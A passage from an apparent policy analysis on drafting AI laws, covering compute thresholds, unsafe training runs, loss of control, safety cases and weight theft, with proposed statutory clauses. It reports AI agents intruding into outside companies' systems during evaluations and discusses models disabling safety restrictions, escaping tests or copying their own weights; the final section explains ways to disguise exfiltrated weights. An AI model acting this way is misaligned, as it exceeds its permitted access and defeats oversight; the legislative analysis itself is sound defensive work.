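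Governments have mostly worried that the threshold covers too much rather than too little. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reports that France and Germany pressed the Commission to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies. Some experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, supported a revision together with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. In April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to an update. Raising the threshold would spare models that are no longer at the frontier, but it would also allow more capable student models and merged models to stay below it.

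The critics are right that no accounting rule can count operations that never take place, such as those saved by a better algorithm or by enlarging a smaller model. Such a rule also cannot make generating a long answer count as training. The critics are less persuasive about reinforcement learning, synthetic data, merging and splitting, because those operations do take place and appear in somebody's hardware records. A careful definition can count them, and the law can cover the rest with a capability test or a power of designation.

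### A model clause

The figures in square brackets are policy choices.

1. "Training run" means all computation that sets or changes the weights of a model, and all computation that generates data, answers or scores for that purpose, whatever anyone calls it and however many stages it has.
2. The total for a model is the number of integer or floating-point operations, at any precision, in its training run, before and after release. Each operation counts once.
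3. The total includes operations that (a) generated material that the developer discarded, (b) trained another model whose weights the developer merged into this one or used as its starting point, or (c) trained another model that the same developer trained to work with this one in a single product.
4. The total excludes operations that (a) only tested the model, (b) answered customers' requests, (c) repeated a calculation to save memory, (d) generated data that an unconnected person had already published, or (e) trained a separate model whose outputs, but not weights, the developer used, unless paragraph 3(c) applies.
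5. Operations by a person's affiliates, by anyone acting on its behalf, and by anyone with whom it has agreed to develop the model count as that person's own.
6. A person is responsible for a model with a total above [10²⁶] if its own operations in that total (a) exceed [10²⁶], or (b) exceed [one-third] of the total that the model had when the person obtained its weights from someone else. All the person's modifications count together.
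7. A person responsible for a model under paragraph 6 is also responsible for any model that it trains on that model's outputs with a total above [10²⁴].

| Phrase | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| "sets or changes the weights" | An inspector can check this by comparing the weights before and after a stage. |
| "generates data, answers or scores for that purpose" | This brings in Elm's synthetic data and the answers that its model writes during reinforcement learning. |
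| "whatever anyone calls it and however many stages it has" | Elm gains nothing by calling a stage "optimisation" or dividing it into monthly updates. |
| "integer or floating-point operations, at any precision" | A developer cannot lower the count by changing its arithmetic. |
| "before and after release" | Continuous training stays in the total, without a test of whether each update is material. |
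| "Each operation counts once" | Merged models with a shared base do not count that base twice. |
| "material that the developer discarded" | The developer needed the rejected text in order to select the rest. |
| "merged into this one or used as its starting point" | This covers averaging and model expansion. |
| "trained to work with this one in a single product" | This adds up one developer's specialist models but not models that a website buys from unrelated companies. |
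| "only tested the model" | A test whose answers the developer later uses for training no longer qualifies. |
| "answered customers' requests" | Without this, saving customers' conversations for training could bring in the cost of running the whole service. |
| "repeated a calculation to save memory" | Two developers that train the same model with different amounts of memory get the same total. |
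| "an unconnected person had already published" | Elm cannot reduce its total by putting its own dataset online. |
| "outputs, but not weights" | The teacher's training stays out of the student's total, and paragraph 7 deals with the student instead. |
| Paragraph 5 | Common control catches Fern as a sister company, "on its behalf" catches a contractor, and an agreement catches an independent partner. |
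| "exceed [10²⁶]" in paragraph 6(a) | This also prevents a modifier of an extremely large model from using more than the threshold without becoming responsible. |
| "exceed [one-third]" in paragraph 6(b) | The hospital that fine-tunes a large model stays out. So would an independent Fern that bought Elm's model at 8.7 × 10²⁵ and added 2 × 10²⁵, or 23%. A legislature that wants to cover that purchase could choose 15%. |
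| "All the person's modifications count together" | A modifier cannot stay below the fraction by working in several steps. |
| "a total above [10²⁴]" in paragraph 7 | The student at 4.6 × 10²⁴ is covered, while small experiments are not. A student that an unrelated company trains also stays out, because this paragraph applies only to the teacher's developer. |

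## Defining an unsafe training run

The number of operations in a training run measures its size, but not whether it is dangerous. Specialists disagree about how dangerous frontier models are, so if a statute banned "unsafe" training runs without defining the term, a court would have to settle a scientific dispute. The drafter has to replace "unsafe" with something that a prosecutor can prove.

Road traffic law offers several replacements for "unsafe". In Great Britain, driving without a licence is an offence however well the person drives. Once the prosecutor proves the driving, the driver has to prove that they had a licence. For speeding, the prosecutor needs a speed limit and a measurement of the driver's speed. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, driving is dangerous if it falls "far below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver" and the danger would be obvious to such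 a driver. Other offences apply only if somebody dies.

| What replaces "unsafe" | Driving offence | What the prosecutor proves | When the developer can know it is in breach | How a developer can evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A missing precondition | No licence | The run began without a licence or a filed safety plan | Before the run | File an empty plan, or call the run something else |
| Breach of a limit or order | Speeding | The limit or order, and the act that broke it | Before the run for a fixed limit; on receiving it for an order | Stay just below the limit, split the run, or finish before an order arrives |
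| A defined level of risk | Dangerous driving | How likely and how severe the harm was, usually through experts | Often only when a court decides | Avoid tests that would reveal the risk |
| A defined event | Causing death by driving | The event happened, and the run caused it | When the event happens | Monitor badly, or describe the event as part of a test |

Juries can judge dangerous driving because most adults know what careful driving looks like. Only a few companies train frontier models, and there is no settled practice a jury could use to decide what a competent and careful developer would do. Defining an unsafe run by preconditions and limits avoids that problem. But a licensed driver can still drive dangerously, so a precondition makes training safer only if meeting it is relevant to safety.

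### Preconditions

The FRONTIER Act, in the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, would not let a large frontier developer "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement. A regulator could prove a breach by checking the register. But the statement contains only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, so a reckless developer with correct paperwork would comply. The penalty of $10,000 a day comes to $3.65 million a year, about 1% of what the smallest developer that counts as large spends on AI per year on average.

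The bill also defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. A model may not have reached that figure halfway through its run, so its developer could argue that it isn't yet a frontier model. But the bill's definition of a frontier developer includes one that has "initiated the training", which supports the opposite reading. A drafter can remove the ambiguity by covering any run that the developer intends or expects to exceed the threshold.

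Other bills apply the precondition to release instead of training. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of models above 10²⁶ operations to take part in a federal testing programme. A company becomes a developer by "taking steps to initiate a training run", and one that refused to take part would be fined at least $1 million a day. But the bill bans only deployment outright, which means giving access to the model "outside the custody of the developer". A company paying the fine could lawfully keep training the model and using it internally.

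The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July, applies even later. A provider must give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before the provider "introduces" it "into interstate or foreign commerce". The bill defines "frontier" by capability, covering models that perform well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A new board would develop the process for deciding which capabilities count. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* points out that the government wouldn't have to approve the model, and the provider wouldn't have to fix anything.

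Warner's bill also gives violators a chance to avoid the penalty. Before suing, the Attorney General must give the provider seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over for testing. A company could release a model without notice, wait for the Attorney General's letter and then comply. If it had published the weights, withdrawing the model would achieve little, because other people would already have copies.

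### Limits and orders

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replaces the word "unsafe" with numerical limits. Its authors would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the resulting system, but they chose to limit the number of operations because operations are relatively easy to define and measure. The draft prohibits post-training (training after the initial pretraining) that uses more than 10²³ operations on models that existed before the agreement. Its authors accept that nobody can stop people from using those models, since many have public weights, but they think governments could stop large modifications.

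A developer can use 10²³ operations to train a dense model with 200 billion parameters on about 83 billion tokens. Although 10²³ is only 0.1% of the operations used to train a 10²⁶-operation model, it may be enough to teach an existing model one dangerous skill. A developer could also stay below a 10²³ threshold by doing several runs of 9 × 10²² operations, unless the rule added them together.

A numerical threshold can cause disputes too. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. The US government later accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, but many seismologists thought the US was overestimating the size of the explosions because it hadn't allowed for differences in the rock. Inspectors with access to a data centre's records can measure training more directly than seismologists could measure a distant explosion.

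With an order, an official decides what is unsafe, and the offence is disobeying the order. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary has to give written reasons for a final order. Anyone who wilfully violates an order could go to prison for up to ten years. At trial, the prosecutor would have to prove the order, the breach and wilfulness, but not that the model was dangerous.

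This moves the hard question from the jury to the Secretary, who can also answer it wrongly. A provisional order can take effect before the Secretary completes the full finding and can last up to 45 days. During that time the developer can ask the department for a hearing, but can go to court only with a constitutional claim. Final orders last 90 days, can be renewed, and are open to ordinary court review.

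The bill addresses several ways of evading an order. An order would also bind the developer's affiliates and anyone who knowingly helps them carry on the restricted work. It would apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained "in substantial part" on its outputs, weights or internal representations. A developer could still finish a run before the Secretary learned of it, or distil the model before the order arrived. The bill automatically covers only distilled models developed after the order, so the Secretary would have to name any earlier one.

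The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), also from July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue an order only after a defined incident. The company would have to keep the ability to stop running the model, cut off its users and shut it down. The bill doesn't list stopping a training run, although "shut down" arguably includes it. Disobeying an order could cost $20 million a day, but the bill has no criminal penalty.

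### Catastrophic risk

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" of very serious harm. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* summarises this harm as killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The risk must also involve one of four capabilities: helping to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; conducting a cyberattack; doing something that would be a crime if a person did it; or evading the control of the developer or user.

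The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same definition and applies it to a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. A training run can therefore create a catastrophic risk before anyone releases the model.

The definition sets a threshold for severity but not for probability. A court would have to decide whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of 60 deaths was "material", and experts might disagree about whether the chance was one in a thousand or one in a million. The harm must also arise from a single incident, so if a model helped to cause ten separate attacks that each killed 20 people, none would reach the threshold despite the 200 deaths in total.

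One of the FRONTIER Act's exceptions excludes information that people could find "in a substantially similar form" somewhere other than a foundation model. A developer could claim that every fact in a set of weapon instructions was already in some scientific paper, even if the model's contribution was to put them in order. A drafter could close this gap by limiting the exception to cases where the public could find the complete instructions, not just each fact.

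A legal test based on risk can reward a developer for not testing for dangerous capabilities, because the developer then has no alarming results to explain. British law on dangerous driving deals with part of this problem. Courts consider what a careful driver would have noticed and anything else the driver knew, such as a fault in the brakes. An AI law could likewise take account of a developer's private test results, but it would also need to require the developer to run the tests.

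Neither American text makes it an offence to create a catastrophic risk. SB 53 relies on transparency, as the California Assembly analysis explains, and uses the term "catastrophic risk" to describe what developers must assess and report. The FRONTIER Act adds a standard for licensed assessors, who check that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That comparison may help an expert write a report, but a developer that expected its model to cure cancer could use it to justify almost any risk.

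Congress may go further. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes negotiations over a duty to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and a government power to block the release of unsafe models. No bill text was public in September 2026. Such a general duty would let courts deal with new dangers, but it has the same weakness as a dangerous driving offence would have if there were no shared idea of careful driving.

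### Loss of control

A law can avoid the need to estimate probabilities by applying only after a specified event. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it results in harm, such as an injury. The FRONTIER Act lists "loss of control of such model" without requiring harm or defining the phrase. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post by a writer who isn't a lawyer, reads this as covering any model that escapes its test environment. A developer could reply that it didn't lose control of a model that its staff stopped within minutes. The bill doesn't specify how long the loss must last or whether the developer must be unable to reverse it.

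The AI Kill Switch Act defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Its examples include changing safety restrictions or gaining access to the system's own weights without permission, which an investigator could prove from computer logs. But because these are only examples, a prosecutor would still have to prove that the system was pursuing an unintended goal, and nobody has a reliable way to prove what goal a model is pursuing. A criminal law should make those acts enough to meet the definition.

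The definition in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act lists seven alternatives, and meeting any one is enough. One covers a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". A chatbot that writes 120 words when an operator asked for 100 fits that description. This does little harm in the bill, because the definition mainly guides what the testing programme studies, but the same wording in a criminal code would make most developers offenders every day.

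Event-based offences also need a link between the developer's conduct and the result. In *R v Hughes* (2013), Hughes had no insurance or full licence but was driving faultlessly when another driver, who had taken heroin, veered into his vehicle and died. Prosecutors charged Hughes with causing the death while uninsured and unlicensed. The UK Supreme Court held that he hadn't caused it merely by being on the road, because the offence required some fault in his driving. An AI statute would likewise have to specify whether a training run "caused" the deaths if a thief stole the model and used it in an attack.

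The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting deadline starts only when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an event has occurred. A developer with poor monitoring may never learn of the event, so the drafter should pair the duty to report with a duty to keep logs and check them.

### The July 2026 incident as a test of scope

*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent intruded into outside computer systems during an evaluation in July 2026, including one belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the two models involved was an unreleased prototype. The incident is a useful test for a definition because it was arguably neither training nor deployment. In the table, the prototype is assumed to have met every bill's size or capability threshold.

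| Wording | Does it cover the incident? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Training run", as in the model clause on counting operations | No | A test doesn't change weights, unless the developer uses its results for training |
| "Deploy" in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | No | OpenAI had not given outsiders access to the prototype |
| Duty to give access before release in the Secure AI Development Act | No | OpenAI was not releasing the prototype |
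| "Loss of control" in SB 53 | Probably not | The law requires resulting harm, such as an injury |
| "Loss of control" in the FRONTIER Act | Probably | The bill requires neither harm nor deployment and has no exception for tests |
| "Development" or "internal use" in the FRONTIER Act's emergency power | Yes, but an order would need more | The Secretary would also have to find an imminent catastrophic risk |
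| "Covered incident" in the AI Kill Switch Act | Doubtful | The bill excludes structured testing and applies to technology that a company makes available to others |

The exclusion in the Kill Switch Act has a sensible purpose, since developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests and a law that treated every such result as an incident would discourage testing. But the bill doesn't say what happens when a test affects somebody else's computers. It defines red-teaming (testing by simulated attack) as taking place in "a controlled environment", so the government could argue that the exclusion ended when the effects left that environment. The company could answer that "other structured testing" has no such condition. The text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, so its drafters probably weren't thinking of this case.

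The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a House bill from June, has a narrower exception. It excludes behaviour only if an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour was its sole cause, the model wasn't in production use, and the behaviour doesn't indicate what the model would do in deployment. The July incident probably wouldn't qualify unless the evaluation was meant to produce an intrusion into real companies. A rule that excluded only events whose effects stay inside the test environment would be simpler, because an inspector could apply it without deciding what the test was for.

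It can be unclear whether a developer has deployed a model by letting an outside partner test it. In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, giving such a partner access to a model is arguably deployment, because the model is available outside the developer's custody. But the FRONTIER Act's definition of deployment excludes access given mainly for development or evaluation.

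### Recursive self-improvement

As Lau and colleagues describe the reported FRONTIER Act redraft, its duties on recursive self-improvement would apply when AI systems help to build new models "with little human involvement". By their account, the redraft's wording wasn't public, so their phrase shows only what a drafter would have to define.

Whether a training run falls under the definition should depend on who makes the most important decisions: what to change in the next model, whether to start the run, and whether to use the result. A definition that excluded runs with any human involvement would cover nothing, because a person always pays for the chips and sets an overall aim. One that excluded only runs in which people wrote all the code would cover ordinary developers whose engineers use coding assistants.

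A firm could satisfy even that test on paper. Suppose AI agents at a developer called Gorse propose 4,000 changes to its training process each week. One engineer approves them all in a 40-hour week, at 36 seconds per change. Gorse has a record of a human decision at every step, but the engineer can't have understood most of the changes.

European data protection law has dealt with a similar evasion. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", which gave companies a reason to add a clerk who approved whatever the computer recommended. The EU's data protection authorities say in official guidance that companies cannot escape the rule by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice went further and held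 that an automated credit score can itself be the decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

An AI law could count a human decision only if the person had the time, information, competence and authority to refuse. Investigators could then check how many decisions the person made and how often they refused. A refusal rate of zero combined with 36-second reviews would be strong evidence that the reviewer's role was nominal. The refusal rate alone wouldn't prove this, since the proposals may all have been good.

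The AI Incident Reporting Act uses another test, requiring a report when a model shows "when unprompted" that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. The words "when unprompted" are probably meant to exclude a model that helps with research because someone asked it to. But they would also let a firm avoid reporting by typing one instruction, such as "improve the next model", and leaving the agents to work for a month.

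The words "recursive" and "self" also create gaps in a definition. A firm could have one model build a different one, then argue that neither had improved itself. It could also improve the software around a model without changing any weights, so that no training run took place. A drafter should leave "recursive self-improvement" out of the operative text and refer instead to any AI model that directs the development of an AI model or system.

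### Safety cases as a precondition

In September 2026 OpenAI took the position that safety cases should precede frontier reinforcement-learning runs. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough in a particular setting. It differs from a list of completed checks because the developer has to explain why the evidence supports the conclusion.

Other industries use safety cases as legal preconditions. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required the operators of offshore installations to submit a safety case to the Health and Safety Executive. Running an installation before the regulator has accepted its safety case is an offence, and it is easy to prove because the regulator knows which cases it has accepted.

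Whether a safety case has been accepted matters more than whether it has been filed. The Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod aircraft, but one of the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and all 14 people on board died. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case was full of errors and that the people involved had treated it largely as paperwork because they assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. If an AI law required only that a developer file a safety case, a similarly flawed document would meet the requirement.

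OpenAI's position could therefore serve as a legal precondition with some changes. "Reinforcement learning" names a technique, so a developer could avoid the rule by switching to distillation or calling the run fine-tuning. A statute should instead cover any training run above a threshold. It must also specify when a developer needs a new case, because developers constantly stop, adjust and restart their runs. The developer could state limits in its case, such as compute and the computer systems the model can reach, and return to the regulator only before exceeding them.

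The main objection is that a regulator with too few experts could delay the whole industry or approve everything. A deadline after which silence counts as approval would reduce delay, but companies could then overwhelm the regulator with long documents. Silence could instead count as refusal, as it does under the Kill Switch Act when a company asks the Secretary to reconsider an order. That protects the public but also stops safe projects, so a legislature that chooses it should also fund the regulator and give developers a quick appeal. The regulator's early decisions would be less reliable than those of an offshore inspector with decades of accident records, because it would have few earlier cases for comparison.

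### A model clause

The clause below makes it an offence to carry out a training run without meeting a precondition, to break a limit, to fail to stop after a triggering event, or to disobey an order. The regulator judges the risk, so a jury never has to decide whether a run was unsafe. "Training run" and "total" have the same meanings as in the earlier model clause, and its rules on affiliates also apply. Figures and words in square brackets are policy choices.

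1. A person must not start or continue a training run that the person plans or expects to take a model's total above [10²⁶] unless the regulator has accepted a safety case for it.
2. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that the training, testing and internal use of the model will not create a catastrophic risk. It must state (a) the maximum number of operations, (b) the computer systems that the model may reach, (c) the test results that would make the person stop, and (d) who can stop the model and how.
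3. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk of more than [50] deaths or serious injuries, or more than [$1 billion] in property damage, from one incident or from several with the same cause.
4. A "control event" happens when a model, without permission from someone entitled to give it, (a) enters or changes a computer system that the safety case does not allow it to reach, (b) changes or disables a safety restriction, or (c) prevents or delays a person from stopping it. It makes no difference whether this happens in training, testing, internal use or deployment, but an event whose effects stay wholly inside a test environment does not count.
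5. The person must keep logs capable of revealing a control event and review them at least [daily]. On learning of a control event, or that the run has exceeded a limit or met a stopping condition in the safety case, the person must stop the run and all use of the model within [one hour] and tell the regulator within [24 hours]. The person may resume only after the regulator accepts a revised case.
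6. If an AI model chooses what to change in the development of an AI model or system, or decides whether to start a training run or use its result, the safety case must cover that arrangement. A human approval counts as a human decision only if the person giving it had the time, information, competence and authority to refuse.
7. If the regulator finds, with written reasons, that a run or any use of the model presents a catastrophic risk, it may order the person to stop or restrict it. The order also covers any model made by changing the model's weights or trained substantially on its outputs, whether before or after the order. The person may appeal to a court within [14 days], but must obey the order in the meantime.
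8. A person who [knowingly] breaks paragraph 1 or 5, or an order under paragraph 7, commits an offence. The prosecutor need not prove that the run was unsafe, and it is no defence that the run was safe.

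## Defining the theft of model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets most of what the developer paid for in training. Elm's hypothetical model, with 200 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, takes up 400 gigabytes and fits on a portable hard drive. Anyone who has that file and knows the architecture can run the model on rented computers, train away its safeguards and pass it on.

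No US statute appears to make the theft of model weights a separate offence. The federal bills of 2026 compared below treat it as an incident that the developer must report, so prosecuting the thief would still depend on older laws. The closest of these are two trade-secret offences from the Economic Espionage Act of 1996.

### Trade-secret theft and economic espionage

Federal prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with both offences in the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). The elements of the offences overlap except for the required mental state and the link to commerce.

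| Element | Theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. 1832) | Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A trade secret related to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce | Any trade secret |
| Act | Stealing, copying or sending it, or receiving or possessing it knowing that someone stole it | The same |
| Lack of authority | No authorisation for the act | The same |
| Mental element | Intent to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and intent or knowledge that the owner will suffer | Intent or knowledge that a foreign government, or its instrumentality or agent, will benefit |
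| Result | None | None |
| Maximum prison term per count | 10 years | 15 years |

Both offences also cover attempts. The listed acts range from sketching to uploading, so a thief gains nothing by choosing an unusual way to copy. Ordinary theft law is often less suitable because the owner of copied information still has it. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a student obtained an exam paper before the exam, intending to read it and put it back. An English court held that he had not stolen the information, because confidential information was not property under the Theft Act.

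The trade-secret offence's link to commerce once left a gap. In 2009, Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer leaving Goldman Sachs, uploaded source code from the bank's high-speed trading system to a server in Germany. The offence then required a product "produced for or placed in" commerce. A federal appeals court overturned his conviction in 2012 because the bank had never meant to sell or license the system. Congress amended the law that year to cover products and services "used in or intended for use in" commerce. A model that a laboratory kept for its own research could have fallen outside the old wording. The new wording probably covers it, but a prosecutor still has to connect the weights to a product or service.

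The mental element, an intent to benefit someone economically, leaves a different gap. Someone who posts weights online because they believe AI should be free, or who wants the model for a cyberattack, may not have that intent. The offence of economic espionage does not require it, but applies only if a foreign government stands to gain. An offence written for weights could drop both requirements and use foreign benefit only to increase the penalty.

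### When weights are a trade secret

Under federal law, information is a trade secret if it has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means, and if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. An early version of New York's RAISE Act used almost the same definition.

The weights of a leading commercial model are easily valuable enough to qualify as a trade secret. To show that Google took reasonable measures to keep its information secret, the Ding indictment lists badge readers and cameras, two-factor logins, logs of file transfers, confidentiality agreements, and limits on which employees could see which documents. The measures only had to be reasonable, so they could meet the legal test even though Ding got past them for a year.

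This requirement makes sense in a law that protects business investment, but in a public safety law it gives a careless developer's weights less protection than a careful one's, even though a thief can do as much damage with either. A safety statute should cover all nonpublic weights and penalise poor security separately.

Weights stop being a trade secret when their owner publishes them. Sharing them in confidence with a cloud host or an outside tester normally doesn't end their protection. The U.S. Congress's text of the AI Incident Reporting Act also provides that a developer doesn't waive trade-secret protection by reporting information to the government.

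Theft is harder to define once weights have leaked. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, somebody posted a link to them on the message board 4chan. Information that spreads widely can lose its legal protection, even if it was first released illegally. In 2004 a California appeals court lifted an injunction against a man who had reposted a program for decrypting DVDs, because so many people had already copied it that it was probably no longer secret. The original thief would still be guilty, because the information was secret at the time, but a person who downloaded the same file a month later might not be.

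### The Ding case

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for its data centres. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he copied text from internal documents into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The government counted 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. During that period a Chinese start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer, and he founded another company in China, Zhisuan, without telling Google about either.

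The indictment's seven categories of trade secrets cover the design of Google's own AI chips and the machines built around them, its systems of graphics processors, the software that runs both, and a custom network card with its software. None consists of model weights. Ding took information about how to build and run a computer that trains models, although his job also gave him authorised access to information about the models themselves.

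The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that a jury convicted him in January 2026 on all 14 counts, one count of each offence for each category. His lawyer had argued that the documents were not trade secrets. Jurors had to mark on the verdict form which documents they believed were trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*.

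In August, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage and left the theft convictions in place. Chhabria had ruled earlier that a foreign government need not have sponsored the theft, as Courthouse News reported. But the prosecution had to prove that when Ding took the files, he meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. Most of the evidence of his plans to work with government bodies came from the autumn of 2023, months after the uploads ended. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria wrote that by then "he developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

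Ding had downloaded the files from his personal account to his own computer in December 2023, when that intent was easier to prove. At a hearing before the acquittal, Chhabria asked how the download could be the same crime as a theft Ding had completed in April. He told prosecutors they had not presented the download to the jury as a separate theft.

In September the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison less one day, followed by two years of supervised release. The standard range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. By October the government was appealing the acquittal, as Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports, and Ding was appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October the State Department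 imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other companies. Its stated ground was that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from a significant theft of trade secrets. That ground doesn't depend on what Ding intended when he made the uploads.

A weights statute can avoid the timing problem by treating each copy, transfer and use as a separate offence and judging the mental element at the time of that act. If an engineer copies a model out of curiosity and sells it a year later, the sale would then be a second, more serious crime.

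### How laws and bills define weights

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act defines a "model weight" as a numerical parameter in a frontier model that is adjusted through training and helps determine how inputs become outputs. The House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the June discussion draft that preceded it, has the same definition.

This definition describes a single number, so it sets no minimum amount. An engineer who put ten weights on a conference slide without permission would arguably have exfiltrated model weights. The definition may also miss the copy a thief is most likely to find. Developers often serve customers a compressed version of a model, made by rounding the trained numbers, and a thief could argue that training never adjusted the rounded numbers. The words "in a frontier model" create another gap, because a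 half-trained model may not count as one yet. Someone who stole the unfinished weights could complete the training elsewhere.

The June draft also defines an "artificial intelligence model" as "the set of parameter values or weights that define a particular mathematical function". Renaming a stolen model doesn't change these values, so the definition resists the simplest form of relabelling. But almost any change to the values produces a slightly different function, so a thief could claim that an altered copy is a different model. The July bill drops this wording and relies on a definition in an existing statute.

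The AI Incident Reporting Act defines "model weights" by function, as parameters, numerical values or other internal artifacts that are "sufficient to reproduce, substantially reproduce, or enable the operational use of the model". This definition covers a compressed copy of the weights but not ten numbers on a slide. The word "sufficient" is a weakness, because a thief whose download stopped at 60% doesn't have enough to run the model, and even a complete set of weights needs the right architecture and software.

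In January 2025 the US Commerce Department took a different approach by creating an export-control category, ECCN 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule restricted sending these weights abroad even when the owner sent them, so the government would not have needed to prove that they were stolen or that the owner had taken steps to keep them secret. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. A drafter can reuse the rule's distinction between published and unpublished weights, but its compute threshold would have left out Brook's efficient model.

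The definitions of reportable incidents also differ in what must happen to the weights.

| Text | Events involving weights | Must harm follow? | Attempts | Escape without a human thief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration | Yes, death or bodily injury | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| June 2026 draft and FRONTIER Act | The same | No | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, though loss of control is a separate incident |
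| RAISE Act, early print | Theft, misuse, accidental release, unauthorised access or escape | No, but the event must be demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm | Not mentioned | Included |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Unauthorised access or theft, or evidence that weights have left or been compromised | No | Included, if the attempt had a credible prospect of success | Included, if a model tries to move weights by itself |

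New York later replaced the early text with a version that closely follows SB 53. The AI Incident Reporting Act goes furthest by also requiring a report when a serious incident was likely and only luck prevented it, such as when a thief runs out of disk space before the download finishes.

Requiring harm may be reasonable in a reporting law meant to spare developers paperwork, although the loss of a complete frontier model then need not be reported under that heading until somebody is hurt. It would be a serious mistake in a criminal law, because harm may come years after a theft and through other people, and the prosecutor would have to trace it back to one stolen file. The offence should be complete as soon as someone copies the weights without authorisation. "Escape" belongs only in the reporting law, because when a model moves its own weights there is no human thief to charge.

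### Altered copies

A thief can change every weight in a stolen model and keep nearly all of its value. Developers change weights in the same ways for legitimate reasons, so the tools are widely available.

The simplest method is to store each weight less precisely. At four bits per weight instead of 16, Elm's file shrinks from 400 gigabytes to 100, which takes about 13 minutes to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. In 2022 Elias Frantar and colleagues compressed a model with 175 billion parameters to three or four bits per weight in about four hours on one processor, with little loss of accuracy. In 2023 Frantar and Dan Alistarh pruned models of that size, removing at least half the weights, again with little loss of accuracy.

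A thief can also rearrange a model's weights without changing its answers. Each layer of a neural network contains many units, and their order makes no difference as long as their connections move with them. Reordering the units puts most of the weights in new places.

Another method is to take only a difference. Suppose a company fine-tunes a public model with weights P and keeps the result, S, secret. A thief inside the company calculates

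D = S − P

and sends out D alone. The recipient downloads P and adds them together to get S. The numbers in D were never the weights of any model. In 2023 the researchers behind Vicuna, a chatbot built on LLaMA, openly used this method for a lawful purpose. They published only the differences, so that they could share their work without distributing Meta's weights.

A fine-tuned model can differ from the original by very few numbers. Many developers fine-tune with an add-on, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two narrow grids of numbers for each large grid of weights. A layer with 12,288 × 12,288 weights has about 151 million of them. An add-on of width eight has 2 × 12,288 × 8 = 196,608 numbers, or 0.13% as many. A rule that protected only "a substantial part of the weights", measured by number, would not cover the add-on, even if the add-on contained everything secret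 about the model.

Finally, a thief can split the file, S, into parts, for example by giving ten couriers a tenth each. With slightly more effort, the thief could generate a file of random numbers, R, and send R and S − R separately. If the random numbers are chosen properly, neither file reveals anything about the model without the other.

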